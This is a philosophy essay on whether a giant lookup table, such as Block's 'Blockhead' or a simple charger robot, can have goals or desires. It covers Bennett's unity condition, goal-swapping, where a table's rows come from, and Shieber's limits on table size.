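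There are good reasons not to count the lookup rule, "find the matching row." Once we know the rule for the thermostat's switch, we learn nothing more from the goal of 68 degrees. But we can't tell from the lookup rule whether Blockhead will end up with lunch, since the rule would be just as true of a table filled with random movements. Bennett justifies goal explanations on the grounds that no physical account would reveal any unity in an animal's food-seeking that the rest of its behavior lacks. The lookup rule doesn't reveal such a unity either, because it covers all of Blockhead's behavior equally.

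Counting the lookup rule as a single mechanism would also rule out goals in too many systems. The planning robot runs the same program every time it chooses a corridor, and a biologist could say of any animal that its neurons fire when their inputs are strong enough. If descriptions this general could replace explanations that cite goals, nothing would have goals.

Bennett's essay describes a creature that thinks and wants as a tight cluster of many mechanisms, each of which makes the creature respond in a certain way to a certain kind of situation. These mechanisms may share most of their matter. The essay does not discuss lookup tables, but if we count mechanisms this way, each row of Blockhead's table could be a separate mechanism that shares the search equipment with all the others.

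The eight-row table for the charger robot does worse on Bennett's unity condition. Its inputs differ only in three parameters, one for each corridor, and its only outputs are the three corridors and waiting. A single mechanistic generalization covers all these inputs and outputs, so the robot fails the condition. But the planning robot has the same inputs and outputs, so it fails too. The condition applies to a system's policy, so it can't distinguish two systems with the same policy. As far as this condition goes, Bennett favors breadth.

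Bennett does not think this condition is the only requirement for having goals. In his 1976 book *Linguistic Behaviour*, he used it to deny goals to an imaginary lake whose behavior tended to preserve the local wildlife, because a simple mechanistic pattern covered the same behavior. Readers objected that this could not be the only reason to deny the lake goals. Bennett came to agree, and added that a goal must help to explain what a system does.

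He gives the example of Joe, who hates about forty cities. All of them happen to have a ward system of government, and no other city Joe knows has one, but he hates each for a different reason. "Joe hates cities with ward systems" is a correct summary of his attitudes, but it doesn't explain any of them or give us reason to expect that he will hate the next such city he visits. The same might be true of a table. If its rows came about by chance, finding a thousand that lead to food would give us no reason to expect the next one to do so.

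So there must be some reason, other than coincidence, that the rows serve the same end. Evolution can provide one, and Bennett thinks a designer can too. He imagines "frozen" animals that have a vast stock of instincts suited to getting G but can't learn. He doubts that any exist, but he would allow explanations of their behavior in terms of G. Blockhead's behavior isn't even frozen, because its keys include everything that has happened to it so far. It can give up a method that has stopped working, as the charger robot did when it met the crate.

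A suitably produced table therefore meets both of Bennett's requirements. But he presents them only as necessary for having goals, and he mentions a third that might also be necessary. Serving the same goal may have to make two input-output pairs more likely to share part of their physical route through the system. In Blockhead, all rows share the search equipment, and two food-getting rows have no more in common inside the chip than a food-getting row and a shoe-tying row. Bennett doesn't develop this suggestion, but it is the part of his account that could distinguish a table from a planner.

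### Block's case for process

Block used the term "psychologism" for the view that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. In the strong sense he intends, two systems could behave identically, and would have done so even with different inputs, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all. His conversation machine is meant to be an example of the unintelligent system.

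An obvious objection to psychologism is that it is prejudiced against minds that work differently from ours. Block describes Martians who trade with humans, contribute to their journals and enjoy their movies. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds use different methods from human ones. For example, one species might reason directly with the sentences of its language, while the other first translates them into a logical code. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians aren't intelligent. His own view doesn't require this conclusion, because it rules out at least one kind of processing but doesn't require all intelligent beings to process information in the same way.

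Block supports the view with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with black against the first and white against the second. He waits for the first grandmaster's opening move and plays it against the second. He then plays the second grandmaster's reply against the first, and keeps copying moves between the boards. He seems to be a genius until people learn his method, which he found in a comic book. Block concludes that the ordinary concept of intelligence includes the idea that good performance can mislead, especially when it merely echoes someone else's intelligence.

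The story does show that people withdraw praise when they learn how someone produced a performance. But a defender of breadth can explain this without psychologism. If one of the grandmasters goes home, Jones has no moves to copy. He lacks the capacity to play well against a single opponent, so his performance misled people about what he would do in other situations. The conversation machine does not have this weakness. Jones is more like a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only because somebody at the other end hears the questions. Block himself contrasts the machine with such a radio.

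Block thinks the machine is unintelligent because its processing is too elementary, not because it echoes. An identical machine that came into existence by cosmic accident would echo nobody, and he says it would be just as unintelligent. He thinks the processing lacks a "richness" that may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits he can't say much more about what this richness is.

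Block argues that he can reject a definition of intelligence without having a better one, just as one could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive. This reply works only if it is about as clear that Blockhead lacks intelligence as it is that paper clips aren't alive. Pelczar rejects Block's verdict, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Turing test calls it less than obvious. The entry suggests that Blockhead's information processing, together with its behavior, might justify attributing some intelligence to it.

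More computation at the time of action would not satisfy Block either. He imagines a machine that predicts what a person would do by calculating the paths of all the particles in that person's body, and then does the same thing. Block still thinks this machine is arguably unintelligent, despite its immense calculation before every act, because it calculates the paths of particles and not, for example, the answer to a philosophical question. So a defender of process has to require the right kind of computation when a system acts, not just any computation.

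Dennett once favored a compromise. According to Block, he accepted a behavioral account of intelligence with the added condition that the system avoid an exponential explosion in how much it searches. Block answers that this gives in to psychologism, since the condition is about the system's internal processing. His answer is fair, although the condition restricts that processing only minimally.

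Even if Block is right about intelligence, his argument may not apply to wanting. A mouse wants food but can't hold a conversation, so a system may be a poor thinker and still have desires. Block does say that his machine has no mental states at all, but his argument is about intelligence, which he understands as the possession of thought or reason. Extending it to desire requires explaining what a desire needs that a table lacks.

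In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson propose that later thoughts have to develop out of earlier ones in the right way. If a brain scientist inserted a probe that caused the thought someone needed to prove Goldbach's conjecture, the proof would not be a sign of that person's intelligence. What happens to people on Monday helps shape how they would respond to things on Tuesday, whereas Blockhead's rows for Tuesday already exist on Monday, and Monday's events determine only which of them the chip will use. They compare this to a recipe for roast duck that sends the cook to another recipe for the sauce. The duck recipe determines that the cook will use the sauce recipe, but it doesn't affect what the sauce recipe contains.

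Pelczar replies that which row is selected really does depend on the past, and that it doesn't matter whether the possibilities exist in advance. Suppose that before Pelczar was born, a demon wrote down everything his brain could ever do. This would not deprive him of a mind. Now suppose his brain has no power to change by itself, and at every moment the demon reads the right page and puts the brain into its next state. Pelczar thinks he would still have all his beliefs and desires. Many early modern philosophers thought that God kept the world going in a similar way, and they didn't conclude that nobody thinks.

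The demon example is a good answer to the complaint that everything is written down in advance, but it is less convincing as a defense of Blockhead. At each moment, the demon produces a whole brain with all its usual internal organization, while Blockhead's chip only moves to another row. Someone who thinks that desires consist in that organization can agree with Pelczar about the demon and still deny that Blockhead wants anything.

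### A body controlled from Mars

Peacocke described a similar case in *Sense and Content* (1983). As Byrne reports it, "The Body" is a human body without a brain, which a computer on Mars controls by radio. The computer holds a vast but finite number of conditionals, which specify what a typical human would do given a certain past and a certain present stimulus. The Body therefore behaves in any circumstances just as a human would. Peacocke concludes that it has no beliefs or desires and is "just a Martian marionette".

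The word "marionette" makes the case seem clearer than it is. People attribute wants to whoever pulls a puppet's strings, so they don't attribute them to the puppet. But no Martian decides what The Body does next, because the conditionals already determine it. Byrne argues that the Martians and the distance are misleading details. He thinks that shrinking the computer and putting it inside The Body's skull should make no difference to what we say about The Body's mind. Without those details, The Body is another Blockhead, and Peacocke's verdict is no more secure than Block's.

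Byrne thinks that interpretationism could survive even if Peacocke were right, because the Ideal Interpreter could be told that she was looking at a hollow shell run from Mars and take this into account. But her verdict can't depend on being told whether the controllers are themselves thinkers, because she would then need facts about minds before she could begin. The Martians might be puppets of Venusians, and the Venusians of Plutonians. And once she is told about internal wiring, her verdict no longer depends on breadth alone. An interpretationist who wants to keep breadth as the only standard has to accept that The Body believes and wants things.

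In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the conversation machine lacks intelligence, but he attributes this to its linguistic behavior rather than its internal processes. If he is right, the example doesn't show that internal processing matters to intelligence. He argues that the example even supports a form of behaviorism, and he cites Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

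The behavior of a machine that only types is easy to fault. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson point out one such fault in John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a man who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The man and the rule book together can respond to the word for "book", but not to an actual book. Similarly, Block's machine can type about sandwiches but can't pick one up. A defender of behaviorism can therefore say that the machine doesn't use words as speakers do.

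This fault disappears when the table controls a body. Blockhead fetches the book when someone asks for it. It is hard to see what could be wrong with its behavior, because by definition it does whatever the human it is modeled on would do. The objection to linguistic behavior therefore works best against a machine that only types. Anyone who denies that Blockhead has desires needs an argument about how it works inside.

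### Changing the goal

The best such argument starts from what a desire does. If Janet stops wanting mangoes, that one change stops her looking for them in the fridge, at the store and at her friend's. A single desire seems to lie behind many possible acts, and to combine with whatever she believes at the time.

The planning robot has something like this. Suppose its owner wants it to go to a loading bay instead of the charger. The south corridor is the shortest way there, followed by the middle corridor and then the north. The planner's program has an entry for the destination. If the owner changes this entry from "charger" to "loading bay", the robot will choose the right corridor in all eight situations.

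The table has no such entry. The owner has to go through it row by row.

| Open corridors | Action for the charger | Action for the loading bay |
|---|---|---|
| all three | take north | take south |
| north and middle | take north | take middle |
| north and south | take north | take south |
| middle and south | take middle | take south |
| north only | take north | take north |
| middle only | take middle | take middle |
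| south only | take south | take south |
| none | wait | wait |

The new goal changes only four of the eight rows, but the owner has to check them all. In the table for 20 observations, that means checking about 1.5 trillion rows.

The same difference affects mistakes. If somebody enters the wrong destination in the planner, every resulting error takes it toward the same wrong room, so an observer who finds one error can predict many more. A wrong entry in the table affects only one situation and may be the table's only error.

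These differences arise because the planner stores the destination separately from the facts about the corridors and combines them when it acts, whereas the table stores only the results.

Pelczar would say that this only makes the table inefficient. He answers a related objection, that Blockhead's search is too wasteful for a thinker, by comparing thinking to keeping a body at a workable temperature. Warm-blooded animals use more energy to do this than cold-blooded ones, but both do it. Likewise, Blockhead may think, only less efficiently. He adds that intelligence doesn't begin at any particular level of efficiency. Human brains are probably not the most efficient possible, and people would not stop being intelligent if more efficient beings turned up.

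This is a good reply to a complaint about how much memory or energy the table uses. But no row of the table contains the destination, so the table isn't a wasteful way of storing one desire. The row for "north only" is the same whether the destination is the charger or the loading bay. An engineer who had the whole table and a map could work out which destination it suited, so in that sense the information is there, but no part of the robot uses it when it acts. The table lacks a state that plays the part of a desire, and extra memory or energy wouldn't supply one.

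Whether Blockhead therefore lacks wants depends on what wanting is. Bennett thinks it better to ask whether "x wants G" helps to explain what x does than to ask whether a desire for G inside x causes the behavior. Pelczar allows that some inner states may be beliefs, but he thinks the input-output pattern is what makes someone a believer. On either view, Blockhead could want lunch without having a separate inner state that is its desire for lunch. The goal-swap argument has force only for someone who thinks that wanting something means being in a state with many effects.

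One reason to think such a table would want nothing is that people use desires to explain why acts change together, and nothing in a table makes them do so. This reason isn't conclusive, because a complete table already handles every change of goal that comes about through its inputs. If Janet loses her taste for mangoes after eating a bad one, her Blockhead copy will stop seeking them after the same experience, since its rows for that history no longer lead to mangoes. Janet and her copy differ in how they would behave if someone altered their insides. Counterfactual breadth doesn't cover such alterations, and it isn't obvious that they should determine whether a creature wants something now.

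It is also unclear how unified human desires are. Bennett describes a wanting creature as a cluster of many mechanisms, and if wanting strictly required a single inner state, some animals and even some people might not qualify. Block considered a similar question about what he would say if humans turned out to work like his machine. He wasn't sure, although he thought the evidence from psychology was overwhelmingly against humans working that way.

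A middle position would say that a system wants G if its behavior is broad enough to satisfy Bennett's unity condition and some state of it helps produce many different G-seeking acts, so that changing that state would redirect them together. The system would not have to work out means to its ends as it acts. This view excludes a thermostat because, although changing its dial setting redirects everything it does, it fails the unity condition. It also excludes Blockhead's table, which satisfies the unity condition but has no shared state that could be changed to redirect its acts together.

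| System | Satisfies the unity condition | Has one state that redirects many acts | Works out means when it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | no | yes | no |
| Blockhead's table | yes | no | no |
| Blockhead's table with a goal switch | yes | yes | no |
| Animal whose hunger activates many learned routines | yes, if the cues and movements vary enough | yes | no |
| Planner with a human range of action | yes | yes | yes |

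The animal is the best argument for the middle position. Its hunger makes it dig in one place and climb in another, and it stops both once it has eaten. Most people would say that it wanted food, even if it had learned every routine beforehand and worked out nothing on the spot. They would be wrong if wanting required online computation, but a theory that required only breadth would not explain why the routines start and stop together.

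The table with a goal switch is the hardest case. Suppose the charger robot's builder writes sixteen rows, eight for each destination, and adds a switch that selects between them. Changing this one setting now redirects the robot in every situation where the destination matters. If Blockhead had a similar switch, the middle position would imply that it wants things, at least to some degree. A defender of process will object that the switch merely chooses between two lists, without connecting "charger" to the route to the charger. In the planner, the contents of the map determine which corridor a destination leads to, so if the map changes, the corridor does too. In the switched table, the builder wrote the effect of each setting separately for each situation.

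The middle position can allow for this by treating the shared state as a matter of degree, as Bennett does with the unity condition. A setting that combines with the system's information about the world counts for more than one that selects a list, and a planner that can take any point on its map as a destination counts for more than a switch with two settings. On this version, people could correctly predict the original Blockhead's behavior by treating it as though it wanted lunch, but no state inside it would be a desire for lunch. The switched table would come a little closer to having a desire, and the hungry animal much closer, and neither would have to plan to do so.

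## If the planning was done in advance, whose goal does the table serve?

Somebody or something had to fill in Blockhead's rows. If one row sends Blockhead to the shop when the bread is moldy, perhaps a person once worked out that response. The thinking would be real, but that person would have done it earlier, not Blockhead. The goal might also belong to that person.

### The programmers' pun

Block writes that all the intelligence his conversation machine exhibits is that of its programmers, and he means this literally. If the machine answers a remark with a clever pun, the pun is on its tape because one of the programmers, Jones, thought of it while imagining a conversation that reached that point. His colleagues could hear the machine make the pun and praise Jones for it.

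One objection is that people design every machine, so this reasoning would deny intelligence to all of them. Block answers that his argument doesn't assume that a designed machine can't be intelligent. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a person's intelligence is her own even if her parents did a great deal to produce it. McDermott's example is a program that plays a game much better than the person who wrote it. When the program finds that it can force a win, its programmer never had that thought and could not have seen so far ahead, whereas somebody did think of the pun in the lookup table.

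Block compares the machine with a two-way radio, since both pass on intelligence from somewhere else. But the radio depends on a person who hears each question, whereas the machine's programmers never see what the judge types and may have died before the test began. Block therefore says that the machine can reply in a way the radio cannot. Even if the programmers kept adding new tape during the test without seeing the judge's remarks, he says, the machine would still be the one responding.

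This account works less well for goals than for puns. The aunt keeps trying to find out whether her nephew has a job, but the programmers who wrote her questions probably didn't care about him. They wanted to write a convincing character and keep their grant. If they made the aunt up, nobody has ever wanted to know whether he had a job. Jones had to think of the pun to write it down, but he could write a determined aunt without sharing her determination. So the goal that best fits the machine's behavior may be one that none of its makers ever had.

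### Where the improbability comes from

A table whose rows all suit the same goal is very unlikely to arise by chance. If somebody fills in the charger robot's eight rows at random, the chance that the robot never picks a blocked corridor or waits while a corridor is open is about 1 in 2,700. With ten corridors, the table has 1,024 rows with eleven possible actions each, and the chance falls to about 1 in 10³⁷⁷.

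Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on AI risk, argues in *GAZP vs. GLUT* that anyone who imagines such a giant lookup table (GLUT) should say where it came from. GAZP refers to an earlier post, *The Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle*, which argues against the possibility of zombies, beings atom-for-atom identical to humans but without consciousness. Yudkowsky is writing about consciousness, but his method of asking where something came from also applies to goals. He compares it to a game that the physicist Richard Feynman played with his father. A toy moves because its spring is wound, the spring is wound because a boy wound it, and the boy could wind it because he ate food that grew in the sun.

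If someone computed the table from a description of a human brain, it produces talk about consciousness because a conscious process filled it in. Yudkowsky compares it to a cellphone, which transmits talk about consciousness when a conscious person is on the line. If someone generated every possible table and picked one that produces humanlike talk, the thinking happened in whatever picked it. If a philosopher stipulates that someone drew the right table by luck, the philosopher is the source of the table's humanlike talk, because she chose that table for her example.

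The cellphone is a poor comparison for the same reason as the radio, since it goes silent when the caller hangs up and the table doesn't. Yudkowsky also thinks that if someone drew the right table by luck, it would not be conscious, because there must be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs. That table has no real source, so his verdict must depend on how it works, as Block's does.

Scott Garrabrant, who studies the theory of agents, has applied similar reasoning to agency. He would like to prove that anything that behaves like an agent must involve the structure of an agent, meaning something like a world model, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will achieve the goal. He says that a giant table, which seems to lack this structure, is not directly a counterexample, because an agent may be needed to find it. A program that prints every possible table doesn't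 refute the idea either, since someone still has to point to the right one. His full conjecture is that the structure will turn up in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever brought it to our attention. He hopes to make this a theorem, but says that its terms still need definitions.

Trial and error is a problem for the conjecture. Suppose nobody knows where the three corridors lead. For each of the eight camera reports, the robot tries all four actions. A simple program keeps the action that gets it to the charger soonest, or the one that uses the least battery if none gets it there. After 8 × 4 = 32 trials, the table matches the planner's. With ten corridors, 1,024 × 11 = 11,264 trials are enough to overcome odds of 1 in 10³⁷⁷. The program needs a clock, a battery gauge and a signal from the charger, but it has no map and never predicts what an action will do.

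Garrabrant could count this procedure as agent-like, but the conjecture would then be much weaker, because natural selection would count too. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Julian Morrison made the related point that conscious creatures came from a process that had no mind, since life began by chance and then evolved.

### Turning a planner into a table

A table copied from a planning program is more closely related to its source, because the two can look like versions of one system. McDermott, for example, mechanically converts a conversation program into Block's table. He assumes that the program models Aunt Bertha's mind and could have beliefs and intentions, then asks at which step of the conversion it would stop being intelligent. He finds no plausible step. The program initially stores the name of Bertha's husband, Herb, in one place. By the end of the conversion, "Herb" appears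 in a huge number of branches and the stored fact is no longer needed. McDermott concludes that people should attribute to the table whatever mental states they would attribute to the original program.

He thinks the lookup step misleads people into picturing a clerk who finds each answer in a book without understanding it. They then credit the machine with only the clerk's understanding, even though the machine contains no clerk. A drawing of the conversation tree shows which reply follows which remarks, but not how the machine works. A full model of a human mind that runs for only an hour would have the same kind of tree.

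The charger robot is small enough to follow the conversion all the way through:

1. The planning program has one entry for the destination, one map and one procedure for comparing routes.
2. The builder makes eight copies of the procedure, one for each camera report. They all consult the same destination entry.
3. The builder writes "charger" into each copy and deletes the shared entry.
4. The builder runs each copy once, keeps its answer and deletes everything else.

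After step 2, one change to the entry would still send the robot to the loading bay in every situation. After step 3, the owner would have to make eight separate changes, and after step 4 there is no destination left to change. So someone who thinks a desire is a state that can redirect many acts together can say that it disappears at step 3, while someone who thinks only breadth matters will say the robot has lost nothing. McDermott's question is harder for people who, like Block, want to deny that the table is intelligent but can't say exactly what intelligence requires.

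McDermott takes a very different view of tables written by people. He imagines an actor who answers the judge live while pretending to be Aunt Bertha. He then imagines a troupe with one actor for every remark the judge might make. Each actor records a reply, and the judge sees only the reply to the remark he actually makes. The troupe then works two remarks ahead, then three, until it has recorded the whole tree of possible conversations before the judge arrives. McDermott sees no point at which a longer delay stops this from being a transmission, so he thinks the judge is in effect talking to the actors in every version.

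While the troupe is only a few remarks ahead, the judge's typing determines which branches the actors work on next. But in the last case of this series, the actors have recorded everything beforehand, so nothing the judge types can reach them. This is exactly how Block's machine differs from a radio.

McDermott's two verdicts are also hard to reconcile. He calls the conversion of the model mindless. But the builder has to work out Bertha's reply to every possible series of remarks, which seems to require running the model on all of them. If the model can think, it thinks then, as the actors did. Yudkowsky says computing a table from a brain in this way would create vast numbers of people, some of them in extreme pain. McDermott could reply that the actors only pretend to be Bertha, while the model really has her beliefs and passes them on. But the actors and the model might produce the same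 rows, and it is hard to see how two identical chips could differ in what they believe.

### Four robots with the same rows

Suppose four charger robots have identical tables that came about in different ways.

| Origin of the eight rows | Why they suit the charger | What represented the charger as a goal | What happens if the building gets a fourth corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer wrote them from a floor plan | She chose each action to get the robot there | The engineer | She can work out suitable new rows |
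| Someone copied them from the planning program | The program compared routes to its stored destination | The program | Running it with an updated map gives suitable new rows |
| The robot tried every action and kept the best | Actions that worked survived | Nothing in the procedure | More trials give suitable new rows |
| A fault scrambled a memory chip | Coincidence | Nothing | Another fault would probably give bad rows |

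A table's origin clearly helps predict the last column. Only the first three tables meet Bennett's requirement that the rows serve the same end for a reason other than coincidence.

Some properties do depend on history. A perfect forgery of a banknote isn't money, even if nobody could distinguish it from a real one by testing it. Many philosophers of biology similarly explain a heart's purpose by what the hearts of the animal's ancestors did. In this sense, the purpose of the first three tables is to reach the charger, and the fourth has no purpose. But a thing can have a purpose without wanting anything, just as a mousetrap is for catching mice although only the person who set it wants them caught.

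A desire is supposed to help explain what its owner does next. If somebody swapped the four chips overnight, every robot would behave the next day as it would have anyway, and would respond the same way to changes inside it. If the engineer's robot wants to reach the charger and the scrambled one doesn't, that difference has no effect on what either robot does.

Davidson accepted a consequence of this kind for people. He imagined Swampman, an exact duplicate of himself that forms by chance in a swamp, and concluded that Swampman would have no thoughts, because thoughts require a certain history. Many people find this hard to accept about a man who walks home and makes himself a sandwich, but much easier to accept about a lookup table that formed by chance. Since both have accidental origins, people must be reacting differently because of what is inside them.

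### A plan made yesterday

On Sunday night, the commuter might write a list of what to do on Monday if the train is missing, the bus is full or anything else goes wrong. On Monday she is half asleep and follows the list. She works out nothing on the way, but she plainly wants to get to work. So wanting an end can't require working out the means at the time of action.

Her desire to get to work is the same whether her sister wrote the list or she found it on the pavement and noticed that it suited her journey, because the desire consists in her own state on Monday morning. If she hears that the office is closed, she stops following the list and goes home, however far she has got.

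The commuter example supports the idea that a plain table has its own goal less than it first appears to. The commuter uses her list because of a desire, while the charger robot has only a list. Its builder could add a row for a closed office, but that would be another entry and wouldn't give the robot a reason to follow the others.

A person can also follow a table without having the goals it suggests. Block mentions someone who memorizes replies in Chinese without understanding the language. Suppose the replies are those of a man pleading for a loan. The speaker doesn't want a loan and doesn't know he is asking for one. He wants whatever made him agree to recite the lines, perhaps a fee. In both examples, we learn what the person wants by asking why they are following the list now.

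### Training without a planner

If a table's goals could come only from its makers, the trial-and-error robot would have no source for its goals, except perhaps the engineer who decided that reaching the charger was a success. Animals have no such engineer. Natural selection favored robins that kept away from hawks, but it has no goals and doesn't represent hawks. If robins want to escape, they didn't get that goal from anyone else. A process that represents no goal can therefore produce creatures that have goals, so the fact that a system came from such a process is not evidence that it wants nothing.

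It doesn't prove that the system wants something, either, though some kinds of training may make this more likely. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while those trained by supervised learning, from examples of the right output, are not. Both kinds learn to give different outputs for different inputs, which is enough for agency by the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria. But Butlin points out that only reinforcement learning is sensitive to how useful an output is as a means, and that it produces systems that exploit how their outputs affect what they receive next.

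This is a good reason to expect different things from the two kinds of training, but it works less well as a rule about individual systems. The trial-and-error robot learned by a simple form of reinforcement, while another robot could learn the same eight rows from examples of the planner's choices. If training alone determined whether a system is an agent, only one of these two identical robots would be an agent.

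Language models are trained through both imitation and reinforcement learning. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) argues, as Yudkowsky does, that an AI system's impressive feats need an explanation because random actions would almost never produce them. He thinks that in practice the system must either search for actions that lead to outcomes it desires or imitate people who already had the skill. He attributes the abilities of language models almost entirely to imitation, although a commenter on his post objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of their training.

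A single act could come from both. When a model meets an error and tries another command, it may be repeating a fix by a programmer who wanted her own code to run, and the habit may have survived later training because it raised a score. The user wants this program to work, but the programmer has never heard of it and the training algorithm only adjusted numbers, so neither of them has that goal. Whether the model has it depends on what is going on inside the model when it tries the second command.

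## How large would the table have to be, and what must a smaller system contain?

A complete table can match a planner only if there is room to store it. The charger robot's table doubles with each extra corridor, and a table of conversations grows much faster. If a real system is too small to hold a table of its own behavior, it must produce that behavior in some other way. It is harder to say how it must do so, and in particular whether it must plan.

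### A table for an hour of talk

Block raises the problem of size as an objection to his own conversation machine. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them also make sense. An hour of conversation might take 100 such sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings. The tree version is smaller because it needs only one reply to each series of remarks by the judge. But if the judge types half of the sentences, the tree must still cover (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ series, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

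Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. If the definition is defended as a law of psychology instead, he answers that any law forbidding his machine would be a law of physics, which limits how much information fits into a given space. Human psychology could be the same in a universe where matter was infinitely divisible and electron-sized creatures recorded the tapes inside something as small as a head.

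This is a good defense of a claim about the concept of intelligence, but it gives no reason to suspect that any actual system is a giant table. Similarly, Blockhead shows at most that a system could behave suitably in every situation without wanting anything. It doesn't show that any system ever will.

Block also thinks a smaller machine might be good enough. The judge could be limited to Basic English, which has 850 words. The machine wouldn't have to be perfect, since people in a long test misread sentences, get bored and ramble. A modest number of conversation trees might suffice if the builders added tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. It picked out key words, so that a remark about the user's father might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Block admits that these tricks only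 postpone the combinatorial explosion. For a long enough test, the machine would be so big that enlarging it further would make it collapse into a black hole, but he suggests that imitating human conversation may not take a machine that large.

### How long could a memorizing machine last?

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated that a lookup table reaches its limit very early in a conversation. In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006), he starts from an estimate that English carries about one bit of information per character, or five per word. The figure is low because the earlier part of a sentence makes the next letter fairly predictable. At 200 words a minute, speech carries about 16.7 bits per second. Each extra second of conversation multiplies the number of possible conversations by 2¹⁶·⁷, or roughly 100,000, and the table has to grow by the same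 factor.

Physicists' estimates imply that the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits. Shieber raises this to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. The base-2 logarithm of 10²⁰⁰ is about 670, so a memorizing machine that filled the universe would run out of stored replies after some 670 bits of conversation, which is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech.

Shieber's *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) refined the estimate. It allows one bit per Planck volume (a cube with sides of about 10⁻³⁵ meters), which is far denser than physicists think possible. It also accounts for the time signals need to cross the store. A machine as wide as the universe would be useless in conversation because a reply from its far side would take billions of years to arrive.

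| Store | Longest conversation it could cover |
|---|---|
| The whole universe, ignoring signal time | 36.6 seconds |
| A universe ten times older, ignoring signal time | 37.2 seconds |
| The largest store that could answer in time | 26.9 seconds |
| A sphere the size of the Earth | 25.2 seconds |
| A sphere with a radius of one mile | 23.1 seconds |
| The one-mile sphere with a terabit in each cubic centimeter | 5.6 seconds |

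Every row except the last assumes one bit per Planck volume. The store in the last row is closer to something people could build, and it would run out after about 19 words. Shieber concludes that the limit is too short for anything worth calling a Turing test, so the memorizing machine is no objection to the test.

He accepts that Block's machine is conceivable, and so that passing the test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. He offers a statistical guarantee instead. Suppose the judge picks series of remarks at random from all possible series. If a machine can reply sensibly to no more than half of all possible series, its chance of replying sensibly to more than three quarters of k random ones is less than e^(−k/16). For 1,000 series, this is less than 1 in 10²⁷. A machine that passes can therefore almost certainly reply sensibly to more than half of all possible series, and no memory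 that fits in the universe could store replies to that many.

The argument depends on random sampling. Judges tend to ask what people usually ask, so a table of answers to popular questions could do well with them even if it covered a negligible fraction of all possible questions. The same is true of goals. A robot that gets around every obstacle its owner usually leaves in the hall may have a row in its table for each one. Getting around obstacles drawn at random from an enormous set would be much stronger evidence against a table.

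### Postponing an explosion or avoiding it

Shieber proposes a "compact conception of intelligence", on which an agent is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any series of remarks without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the series. This resembles the condition that Dennett once accepted, which Block criticized for being about internal processing. Block also criticizes the claim by the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that the task of intelligence is to "avert" an exponential explosion of search, because "avert" is ambiguous.

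The requirement that an intelligent system avoid combinatorial explosion may mean only that it must postpone the explosion for long enough. Block's machine might then count as intelligent, because clever engineering might delay the explosion until the test was over. The requirement may also mean that the system must avoid the explosion altogether. Humans might then not count as intelligent, because the brain may also use methods that require exponentially more resources as tasks get longer, and may succeed only because its tasks are short.

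Shieber's figures largely resolve the worry about postponement, since a pure table can't postpone the combinatorial explosion for even a minute. A few trees with a bag of tricks could last longer, but much of the machine's performance would then depend on the tricks, and it would be less obvious that the machine was unintelligent. His definition also helps with the worry about humans, because it limits storage but not search. A person may take exponentially longer to solve harder puzzles, but her brain doesn't grow exponentially as a conversation goes on.

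A limit on size excludes memorization, but it doesn't give Block everything he wants from a theory of intelligence, because it leaves open which of the remaining processes would count as thinking or wanting. His particle-calculating machine is compact, yet he thinks it is arguably unintelligent. It might run for a decade on the same equipment it needs for an hour, because it keeps solving the same equations.

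### Ruling out a table by counting answers

*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* applies the same idea to a single program of known length. A table needs an entry for every input it answers, so if the program gives enough right answers, a table of them would be too long to fit inside it. A program that calculates a function stays the same length however many inputs an observer tries.

Suppose an observer has tried N inputs and received N correct outputs, and all 2N of these strings are different. The strings may be very long, so the table can store a short codeword for each one and leave another part of the program to expand it. The program must be able to tell where one codeword ends and the next begins. If the codewords have lengths l₁, l₂ and so on, this is possible only if they satisfy the Kraft–McMillan inequality:

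2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + ... + 2^(−l₂ₙ) ≤ 1, where the last term is for codeword number 2N.

We can think of this as a budget. A one-bit codeword uses up half of it, and a three-bit codeword uses an eighth. The total length is smallest when all the codewords have an equal share, 1/(2N), so that each is log₂(2N) bits long. The table therefore needs at least

2N log₂(2N) bits.

Four pairs give eight entries of three bits each, or 24 bits. The bound exceeds the length of a 100,000-bit program at N = 3,871, since 7,742 entries of about 12.92 bits each take just over 100,000 bits. About 3,900 correct pairs are therefore enough to show that such a program isn't a pure lookup table. In practice fewer would be enough, because the bound leaves out the parts of the program that search the table and expand the codewords.

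Repeated outputs reduce the storage a table needs, because an output that appears k times in N rows takes only log₂(2N/k) bits per row. If the charger robot's four actions are equally common in its table for 20 observations, each action takes 3 bits and each history takes about 41 bits. With 1.5 trillion rows, the table takes up about 8 terabytes. The planning robot needs only a small map and a short procedure for comparing routes.

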